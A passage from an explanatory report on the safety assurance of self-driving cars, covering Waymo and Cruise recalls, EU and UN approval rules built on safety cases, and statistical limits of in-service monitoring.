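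Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, claimed that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, described one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear, dry morning in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to the staff who advise the cars remotely: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

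The car had stopped correctly, but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer, so even a perfect test of the driving software would not have revealed this failure. Testers would have had to include the remote staff, working with the images and time they have in real use.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy worked. The agency noted that most of the incidents identified in its investigation had occurred after the update was complete on 17 November 2025. The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have had some effect. The faulty software had been in wide use for only two months before the update, whereas nearly a year passed afterwards, and NHTSA gives no figures for how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. The agency has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

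Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation is cited only if someone notices it. The November update is the clearest case of a fix that passed its tests and then failed. Waymo wrote in its filing that it deployed the update after successful validation.

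### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The water swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

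Waymo had evidently anticipated floods, because its software could detect them, but the car failed to respond properly. The Next Web attributes this to the lack of any hard-stop condition for water, but Waymo left the cause blank in its filing and did not mention earlier tests. Either nobody had tested deep water on a fast road, or the tests had covered detection but not what the car did next.

As an interim remedy, Waymo reduced the ODD by changing its maps and keeping cars away from areas where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. This works only if Waymo knows about the flood risk before its cars reach the water. One month later, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and flooding began before the National Weather Service issued its warning. A Waymo car got stuck in a flooded street. Waymo said it had to recover only that car and that the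 water had briefly held up "a handful" of others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Waymo suspended service in Atlanta for a week and also stopped service in Austin, Dallas and Houston.

Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that official alerts are only one of the inputs it uses to monitor the weather. It did not answer when the newspaper asked what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road. Weather services do not forecast burst mains, so a car would be safe only if it stopped at deep water by itself. Waymo was still developing its final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

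### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. The software may not have recognised the works in some of these cases, and in others it gave more weight to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway.

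Waymo took its cars off the freeways the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. An update helped the cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones higher priority and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June. But in November California barred Waymo from its freeways because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall for closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances", was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from it.

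Roadworks are an ordinary hazard, and UN Regulation 157 mentions them as a possible test. It also mentions people directing traffic, who were the subject of another Waymo recall in November. In that case, a car followed an officer's directions, then something briefly hid the officer from view and there was a collision. The freeway filing does not describe how Waymo had tested lane closures before it offered freeway trips, but the sequence of repairs suggests that each one dealt with one form of the problem and left similar forms unfixed. For example, knowing about planned closures in advance does not help a car that finds a gap between cones and treats it as open road.

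Five Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on one day in Phoenix, and seven did so on one day in the Bay Area. People make this mistake too, but Waymo's cars share the same software, so when one misreads a closure, others that meet it are likely to do the same. A fleet's miles are therefore not independent tests.

### A power cut and a collision in San Francisco

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and Waymo had to withdraw its cars from the streets. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars' inability to drive without working signals. Waymo said instead that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that the blackout created a backlog of requests. If so, Waymo had planned for dark signals, and the failure came from the number of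 cars that needed help at once. Repeatedly testing one car at one dark junction would not have shown this. Waymo would have had to simulate a citywide blackout with a limited number of remote staff.

The most serious case involved another company, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In San Francisco in 2023, a collision threw a pedestrian into the path of one of its driverless taxis. The taxi ran over her and dragged her a distance that Liu and colleagues put at about 20 feet. Cruise recalled its software because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes because it clears the road, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car.

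Cruise had foreseen collisions and programmed a response, but it is unclear whether the company had tested that response with someone trapped under the car. Many tests could not have covered that situation. A cut-in test, for example, usually ends when the vehicles touch, and the examiner records a failure. In this case, much of the harm came after the first contact and depended on what the car did next.

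California had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. InsideEVs reports that the state then suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations, declaring the vehicles "not safe for the public's operation". According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its permit for public service and its permit to test without a driver.

### How much ordinary conditions matter

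All of these situations were foreseeable, since most people have come across roadworks, a school bus or a broken traffic light. Liu and colleagues, drawing on a larger set of crashes, argue that testing concentrates too much on rare events and that testers should also check basic skills. They cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

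*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of vehicles driven by people. In most similar situations, crashes were less likely with automated driving. The exceptions were two everyday situations, driving at dawn or dusk, where the odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as for human drivers, and turning, where they were 1.98 times as high.

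But the 90% doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe, because most driving takes place in ordinary ones. Suppose 97% of miles are driven in ordinary conditions, along with 90% of crashes. The other 3% of miles then account for 10% of the crashes, which makes an unusual mile about 3.6 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. The study has data on crashes but not on miles driven, so it can't show how much more dangerous unusual conditions are. The result for dawn and dusk has the same limitation, since it could partly reflect when automated cars were on the road.

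Whether a crash counts as "ordinary" also depends on what the crash report records. The January incident in Austin took place in daylight, on a dry road, in clear weather. If a form lists only those conditions, the incident would count as ordinary, and details such as a pedestrian's reflective strips or a gap between two cones would go unrecorded. Some of the 90% may therefore involve rare combinations of common things. The figure also counts a dented bumper the same as a death, so testers can't use it to find where the worst harm occurs.

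Liu and colleagues are right that a system can fail at everyday tasks, and an authority that tested systems only with tornadoes and elephants would miss those failures. The fleet failures also support testing more variations of common situations. They give no reason to stop testing rare ones, since a flood on a fast road, which is rare in most cities, carried a car into a creek.

### Why the average can be good when one situation goes wrong

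Waymo's crash statistics can be accurate and its recalls justified, because a fault in an uncommon situation barely changes the overall crash rate. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, wrongly passes 1 bus in 100, and injures a child in 1 of every 1,000 such passes. The fault would then cause one injury crash per billion miles. At its current rate, Waymo has about 670 injury crashes in that distance, and human drivers would have 3,770. Repairing the fault would reduce Waymo's total from 670 to 669.

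A parent or a regulator may still reasonably want the fault repaired at once. Nearly all of its risk falls on children at bus stops, who get little of the benefit from fewer crashes at junctions. The same circumstances will also produce the fault again in any car with that software, whereas one person's lapse doesn't spread to other drivers.

Some of the failures don't appear in crash statistics. The 12 citations involved no collision. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed freeway lanes, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways anyway. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and points out that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report. A patient's death caused by such a delay would not change Waymo's rate of serious crashes.

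The average also combines many software versions. Waymo groups them because a single version rarely drives far enough for a meaningful comparison. The release that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months, or roughly 17 million of the 271 million miles. If it had doubled the rate of injury crashes in that time, the overall rate would have risen by only about 6%, from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 0.58 to 0.78, so even a fault that doubled injury crashes for two months could have gone unnoticed in the total.

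## How do approval rules deal with what tests cannot show?

Even if an authority added stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes to its tests, the next failure would probably come from something it had not tested. Regulators in the European Union and at the United Nations therefore now rely heavily on evidence from the manufacturer, though they still test the vehicle. The manufacturer has to explain why its results also justify confidence in situations that nobody tested.

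### The European rules of 2022

UN Regulation 157 combined its tests with an audit and a hazard analysis. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended this approach to vehicles that need no driver. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in predefined car parks. The Commission judged these systems too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime.

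A risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria and derives from them the targets its results must meet. In doing so, it must consider accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the technology. It then reports how it selected its scenarios, which tools it used, what it found and how uncertain the results are. The authority has to judge whether to accept the manufacturer's criteria and evidence.

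Low sun that dazzles cameras is one of the regulation's examples of a critical condition, so a manufacturer would have to consider it. But engineers can't tell from the condition alone which gaps or vehicles would make it dangerous for their system.

The EU also limited manufacturers to 1,500 registrations of each type of these vehicles per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on European law. This limit reduces the harm from a mistaken approval. If 1,500 vehicles each drive 30,000 miles in their first year, they cover 45 million miles. A system with five times the average American death rate would cause two or three deaths over that distance, compared with about 160 if 100,000 vehicles each drove 30,000 miles. The limit also slows learning about how safe the system is, since 45 million miles are far too few to measure a death rate. In March 2026 the Commission lifted the limit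 for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

Authorities had no detailed guidance on the tests they should conduct themselves until three years after the regulation, when the Commission's Joint Research Centre published it (JRC, 2025).

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They cover systems that need a driver on standby as well as those that need none. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

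A safety management system is the set of responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the authority reviews this argument instead of following fixed test procedures.

### An approval under Regulation 185

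The authority, or a technical service it designates, audits the manufacturer's safety management system. Germany's approval authority, the KBA, already requires this under the EU regulation. Its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists a certificate for that system among the preconditions for approval.

Under the draft UN guidance, auditors check that the company's safety policy covers its principles, the risks of its work, how it organises responsibility, its commitment to safety and how it involves staff. Such an audit can reveal that nobody in a company has the power to stop a release, but it may not show whether the company has good judgement or only good paperwork. Some proposals from July 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would make that even harder to tell. One would have auditors check that training plans exist, instead of expecting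 the company to develop competence through structured training. Another would drop the word "effective" from the guidance on communication channels. Auditors can more easily verify that a plan or channel exists, but they learn less about safety by doing so.

The manufacturer also describes the ODD. Under the EU regulation, the system must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and road type, and respond when it is about to leave its ODD. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that manufacturers have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition gives them more to validate.

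Most test results come from the manufacturer's own simulations, test tracks and road trials. UN News (2026) reports that these test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. The Alliance calls the draft criteria for simulation extremely prescriptive, because some of them cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also complains that the criteria set no threshold for sufficient validation. Such a threshold is much harder to set than rules about who may operate a simulator, because a few hundred road tests can't show that the simulator reproduces rare failures.

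The authority then runs *confirmatory tests*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an explanation of these tests that the European Commission proposed in April 2026. The assessor chooses scenarios that suit the system, its ODD and the claims in its safety case. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and the authority may run them in simulation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, proposed that the tests' purpose should be to verify that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate.

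An authority can check a manufacturer's test results quite well by repeating a small number of the tests. Suppose the manufacturer submits 20,000 results and the authority repeats 60 of the tests, chosen at random. If all 60 results agree, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the submitted results are wrong. But those 60 runs would be very weak evidence about the driving itself, because they could not rule out a system that fails in 4% of the submitted scenarios. They would provide no evidence about scenarios that the manufacturer left out.

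SAE's second proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs, was to let the assessor identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests, or vary the tested scenarios to check whether they are representative. This would help with gaps the assessor notices, but an assessor who had never thought of reflective strips on dark clothing would not ask about them.

Finally, the authority decides whether all this evidence shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Sidley notes that the rules contain no single performance threshold, so the decision is a matter of judgement. The text doesn't always guide that judgement. A British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provisions for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. The guidance document is meant to make authorities'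 practice more uniform, but GlobalAutoRegs lists its planned adoption date as March 2027, after the regulation is due to enter into force.

### How a safety case reaches untested situations

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Take the cut-in with a low sun ahead. A manufacturer may have few chances to test it, because the sun is in the right place only briefly and clouds often hide it. But suppose the car has radar as well as cameras. Its safety case might then include the following:

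| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cut-ins with a low sun ahead. |
| Argument | Radar does not depend on light. At worst, a low sun makes the cameras useless, so the system will do at least as well as it does with its cameras covered. |
| Evidence | With its cameras covered, the system passed 3,000 cut-ins drawn at random from ordinary daytime driving. |

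The 3,000 tests put the failure probability with covered cameras below 1 in 1,000, and the argument extends this bound to low sun without requiring any tests in low sun. Engineers similarly use mechanics to extend the results of a brake test to other speeds. In both cases, knowledge of how the system works allows measurements to be applied to untested situations.

This argument is far less reliable than mechanics, but the assessor can at least see what its conclusion depends on. It assumes that drivers leave the same gaps in low sun as at other times, which would be false on the road where commuters drive west every evening. It also assumes that glare is no worse than a covered camera. A learned driving system might handle a black image well but rely on a washed-out one that appears to show an empty lane, even when the radar detects a car.

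The authority can aim its confirmatory tests at this weak point by running 12 cut-ins towards a low sun. If the claim were true, the chance of any failure in those runs would be only about 1%, so even one would make the claim hard to believe. Twelve passes would add little, because on their own they only put the failure probability below about 22%. The authority's tests are therefore most useful for finding errors in the argument.

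Every uncertain assumption also lowers the confidence that the argument can support. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of the bound for covered cameras and 90% sure that glare is no worse. The doubts add up to 15%, so the two steps together guarantee only 85% confidence in the claim, even if the gaps are the same. If a full safety case depends on 100 such steps, the assessor must be 99.9% sure of each one to guarantee 90% confidence in the conclusion. For a learned system, few arguments about untested situations are likely to justify that much confidence.

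### The competent and careful human driver

Regulation 185 requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the British Department for Transport's consultation on Britain's own safety standard, explains that this is a higher standard than the average driver. In workshops the department commissioned, members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and they tended to describe such a driver by behaviour rather than crash statistics.

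The draft UN guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says that manufacturers should explain how they interpret the standard and account for national differences. It does not prescribe a method or presume that one is better than another. Manufacturers may compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour or combine several approaches.

A comparison with a reference driver can use a model like the one in Regulation 157. This gives a clear answer, but only for the scenarios that engineers simulate. A model of emergency braking also leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. A careful driver often avoids the emergency by slowing down near a queue in case someone pulls out.

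Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval authority have developed a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. In a behavioural assessment, examiners check whether the car keeps its distance, gives way and adapts to the conditions. They can observe these behaviours directly, but a good drive does not establish that a learned system would detect and interpret what is on other streets equally well.

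Crash rates measure safety more directly, but a new system has no long record, and nobody knows how often careful drivers crash. An exact benchmark is not always needed, because careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average to have fewer injury crashes per mile than Waymo's cars. The Department for Transport cites earlier Waymo results in support of its proposals, but cautions that they concern one operator and may not apply to others or to British roads.

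These methods can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. Waymo's fleet compares very well on injury crashes, but its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which a careful driver would not do. An authority that looked only at crash rates might approve such a system, while one that looked at behaviour might refuse it. The draft guidance does not settle whether good average safety can make up for poor behaviour in a particular situation. Manufacturers propose an answer, and authorities accept or reject it.

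The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) both told NHTSA that the standard lacks objective criteria. The Alliance wants performance measures based on scenarios. These would be easier to apply, but a system could again meet them by doing well in the listed scenarios. The Alliance also objects to the draft rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no driver can guarantee this. It would prefer to require the absence of unreasonable risk, which is achievable but again requires judgement.

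### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A manufacturer whose cars have driven millions of miles without a serious crash could easily make the same mistake.

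One remedy is for a separate team to argue the opposite case and search for situations where the system would cause harm. The authority can do some of this itself when it reviews the arguments and chooses its confirmatory tests. A fixed test list doesn't remove the bias either, since developers can tune a system to the list without asking where else it might fail. A safety case at least makes developers write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

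The manufacturer also chooses which test results to submit. Suppose a system fails in 3% of scenarios. It has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random tests, but if the manufacturer runs five campaigns of 100 tests, there is a 22% chance that the system passes every test in at least one of them. A safety case that reported only that campaign would be misleading about the system, even if it described the campaign accurately. An authority can guard against this by asking for a record of every campaign, including those the manufacturer abandoned.

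Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It asks NHTSA to evaluate them itself or require independent experts to do so. The Alliance doubts that outside review would solve the problem. It argues that rules about a company's processes depend on the judgement of whoever applies them, and that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess a system across the full range of complex situations. The Alliance is probably right that manufacturers know far more about their systems than most reviewers do. But that is also a reason not to let manufacturers decide whether their own safety cases are good enough, because an outside reviewer who can't follow the argument can at least refuse to accept it.

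Expertise will also vary among authorities. A manufacturer can seek approval in one country, and if it is granted, the other countries that apply the regulation have to recognise it. Differences in expertise matter little for a brake test, because every laboratory measures the same stopping distance. Judging whether glare is worse than a covered camera takes specialists in machine learning, and a small authority may have few of them. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to those that grant one. This protects the receiving countries if the granting authority is competent, but they have to trust that it is.

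An approval that covers several countries must also deal with their different traffic rules. In comments on draft approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that an audit is not enough to verify that a car complies with another country's rules. It wants authorities to check compliance in real driving in each country the approval covers, and to test whether the car recognises a border and adapts when it crosses. These tests would provide direct evidence about differences between countries, but would reduce the time and money that mutual recognition saves. In Britain, the government plans to decide separately, after type approval, whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally on British roads without a driver.

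UN members are trying to reduce these differences in practice. A workshop on implementing the new rules first met in October 2026 and can continue until November 2028. Also in October 2026, the European Commission proposed harmonising safety management audits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission also wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which would apply to events like the San Francisco power cut. Common guidance can lead authorities to ask the same questions, though some may still judge the answers better than others.

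### When and where the rules apply

Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 at the earliest, because countries can still object to it under the United Nations treaty notice. Until it does, it is formally a draft, and no authority can grant an approval under it. Press reports gave different dates for the new rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expected them to enter into force about a month after their adoption in June.

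Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Britain. The law firm Bennett Jones writes on Mondaq that members must implement regulations made under this treaty. According to the notice, however, a country can object to the regulation or declare that it will not apply it from that date. Bennett Jones expects the EU to soon require compliance for the sale of cars with automated driving systems.

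Global Technical Regulation 26 contains corresponding requirements for members of a 1998 treaty, including the United States, Canada and China. It has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of it. A country that concludes it cannot do so must tell the UN forum why in writing.

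China has moved fastest. It published its first mandatory standard for these systems on 30 July 2026, as SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but are more detailed. IGARR's *China* (2026), describing the version published in March, lists both an assessment of the safety case and conformity tests, so China has added safety cases while keeping prescribed tests.

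Canada helped sponsor the global regulation and consulted the public on it in spring 2026, but it still has to amend its own safety standards. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, as they do in the United States. American law also requires federal standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance argues that rules on safety cases and management systems go beyond the usual scope of those standards, which concern the vehicle's performance rather than the company's internal processes.

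NHTSA has so far chosen to update its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation whose possible topics include safety cases and safety management. Federal law doesn't require a manufacturer to show anyone a safety case before it sells a self-driving car.

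## What can monitoring after release establish, and what can it miss?

Even a manufacturer with a good safety case has much to learn about its system once customers use it. In-service monitoring means collecting, analysing and reporting safety data from vehicles already on the road. IAMTS and CITA, two international associations of testing and inspection bodies, argue for it in *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023). They point out that valid statistical proof of how the vehicles perform in real operation "cannot be provided before market launch".

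Monitoring after release records how self-driving cars behave in the conditions they actually meet. Cars in service encounter rain, trams and vehicles cutting in as often as these occur in real use, so evaluators don't have to estimate how common each situation is or weight the results to match. The cars also encounter situations that no test catalogue lists.

After release, a system also drives far more miles than it did in testing. Suppose it fails once per 5 million miles on average. A pilot that drives 100,000 miles a week would have its first failure after 50 weeks on average, with a 35% chance of going a whole year without one. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have its first failure after about nine days on average. But the failure only helps if someone notices it and acts on it.

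### From an event to a checked repair

Suppose a car passes 30 centimetres from a cyclist because its software misjudged the width of the bicycle. For monitoring to catch this, the car has to record the moment, and onboard software has to flag it as unusual because the car can't upload everything its cameras film. A reviewer must then recognise a safety problem in the recording, and the company may have to report it. Engineers look for the cause, change the software and check that the change works on the road.

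Losses at each step compound. If the car records 90% of such events, the software picks out 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, 65% of the events reach the engineers. For the fleet in the example, this delays the first useful report from nine days to about two weeks, which hardly matters. Losses matter much more if they are not random. Software that flags hard braking will miss every cyclist the car failed to detect, because the car didn't brake.

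Finding the cause of an event can take longer than detecting it, especially in an end-to-end system, where engineers can't easily trace a decision to one component. In the school-bus case, 89 days passed between the faulty release and the completed update.

The last step, checking that the repair worked, takes more driving than finding the fault did. If the failure occurred once per 5 million miles and the repair did nothing, there would still be a 5% chance of driving 15 million miles without seeing it again. The large fleet covers that distance in under four weeks and the pilot in almost three years. If only 65% of events reach the engineers, they need 23 million miles for the same 5% chance. NHTSA's recall query on Waymo's school-bus repair is an official check of whether a repair worked.

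### What manufacturers have to report

The American crash-reporting rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which was issued in April 2025, took effect that June, and runs for three years from the date of issue. It applies to the manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and covers driver assistance as well as automated driving. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system handed back control just before impact. The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if it has heard only an allegation.

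The European Union's 2022 regulation for driverless vehicles covers more than crashes. It also requires yearly figures per kilometre or per hour of operation.

| Event | US order | EU regulation, as adopted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or death in a crash | Within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital | Without delay if someone needs medical assistance |
| An airbag opens | Within five days | Without delay |
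| A pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit | Within five days, even if unhurt | Without delay if there is an injury or enough damage |
| Property damage only | Within five days if a vehicle needs towing; otherwise by the 15th of the next month, with exceptions below $1,000 | Without delay if the damage exceeds a threshold |
| The system operates outside its ODD, or fails to bring the car to a safe stop when necessary | No report unless there is a crash | Within a month if the manufacturer has to remedy it, and in the yearly report |

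The yearly European report must also show that the system's safety in use is consistent with what the manufacturer claimed before release. The authorities and the European Commission can ask for the supporting data, and the manufacturer must disclose how it processed the data. Under the EU's general law on type approval, authorities can require corrective measures, restrict sales or order a recall.

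In the United States, a company that reports crashes late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report about 5,400 crashes of automated vehicles a year (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It plans to turn its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation.

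The American order does not require a report when a car blocks an ambulance or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA wrote to developers in July 2026 that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The agency can investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them from other sources, such as complaints or the news.

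UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, also requires manufacturers to monitor and report. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance includes report templates and thresholds for a "critical occurrence". One criterion is how abruptly a collision changes the vehicle's speed. Cybersecurity and maintenance problems are reportable too. One proposal would require manufacturers to report any threat identified to a safety-relevant control unit, even if no one has compromised it.

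Some of the monitoring rules still need work. In October 2026 Britain told the UN working group that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent. At the same meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission asked for objective, measurable criteria and for explicit links from monitoring findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. Without such links, an authority could receive every report on time and still have no rule for when it must reconsider the approval. Under the 1958 treaty, a country that finds vehicles that don't conform to their approval informs the authority that granted it, and that authority must ensure that the manufacturer corrects them. A proposal for the older Regulation 157 would have authorities share remedial actions through a common database within 14 days.

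Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government wider powers than the American order does. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and publish a yearly report. It can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation, fine companies and demand information. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. The Department for Transport may also use the national safety principles for monitoring, so a car could fail to meet them by driving badly, even if it doesn't crash.

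These powers are not yet in full use. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) says that much of the framework still depends on secondary legislation. A government call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, covers regulation in use, sanctions and incident investigation. Details such as reporting deadlines are still to come.

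### When a rise in the count means something

Suppose a fleet averages 10 injury crashes a month and has 20 in the month after an update. If nothing had changed and the crashes were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be about 0.35%, so the engineers have good reason to suspect the update. Rarer events, such as serious injuries, are harder to interpret. If the fleet averages one a month and has two after the update, the rate has also doubled, but chance alone produces two or more in 26% of months.

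An alarm for rare events must therefore either give frequent false alarms or miss most real increases. To keep false alarms below 2% of months, engineers can set one alarm at 18 injury crashes a month and another at four serious injuries. If the true rate doubles, the injury-crash alarm goes off in 70% of months, but the serious-injury alarm goes off in only 14%.

Tracking more kinds of event makes false alarms more common. If a company tracks 100 kinds and expects ten of each a month, there is a 30% chance that at least one will double by luck in a given month. Someone who searches a year of crash reports for a pattern will probably find one, and then needs fresh data to check whether it is real.

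Repeated checks cause the same trouble. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, there is a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Statisticians deal with this through *sequential tests*, which allow for the fact that someone keeps looking. To watch for a doubling, engineers can calculate

R = 2^k × e^(−E)

where k is the number of events since the update and E is the number they would have expected by then at the old rate. R measures how much better a doubled rate explains the count than the old rate does. If the engineers raise the alarm when R reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, even if they check every hour for years. Twenty events where ten were expected give an R of 48. Two where one was expected give only 1.5.

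If the rate really has doubled, R takes on average as long to reach 20 as it would take for eight or nine events to be expected at the old rate. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that would be about three weeks for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. For crashes with a serious injury or death, at roughly 0.01 per million miles, it would be more than three and a half years, and the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times by then.

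The calculation assumes that engineers start counting when the fault appears. If the fault appears later, say with the first snow, months of normal driving will have pushed R close to zero, and the alarm will come late. Engineers can keep R from falling below 1 so that the test reacts faster, but then the 5% limit no longer holds and the test will eventually raise false alarms.

### Near misses as an early sign

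Serious crashes are too rare for their counts to reveal a change in risk quickly, so manufacturers also track more common events that come before them, such as near misses. If near misses are 100 times as frequent as crashes, manufacturers can detect a doubling in their rate 100 times sooner than a doubling in the crash rate. But a rise in near misses may not mean that more crashes will follow.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of possible danger indicators, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Its researchers used data from SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a randomly chosen crash is compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the crash ranks as more dangerous 88.3% of the time by distance to the vehicle ahead and 83.2% of the time by time to collision.

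That is well above the 50% of a coin toss, but the indicator would be a poor alarm for single events. With a typical indicator of this quality, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes also flags about 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, there are about 25,000 false alarms for every crash caught. Some of the indicator's ability to distinguish crashes from normal driving may also be automatic, since vehicles about to collide are necessarily close together.

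A fleet operator can tolerate false alarms if it only tracks whether the number of alarms rises. But it then has to assume that near misses and crashes rise and fall together, which the Commission's comparison does not test. An update that made a car brake earlier and harder for other traffic would reduce near misses ahead of it but might cause more rear-end collisions. The study also recorded human drivers, whose crashes often begin with a glance away from the road. A learned system does not glance away, so its near misses may come from different mistakes.

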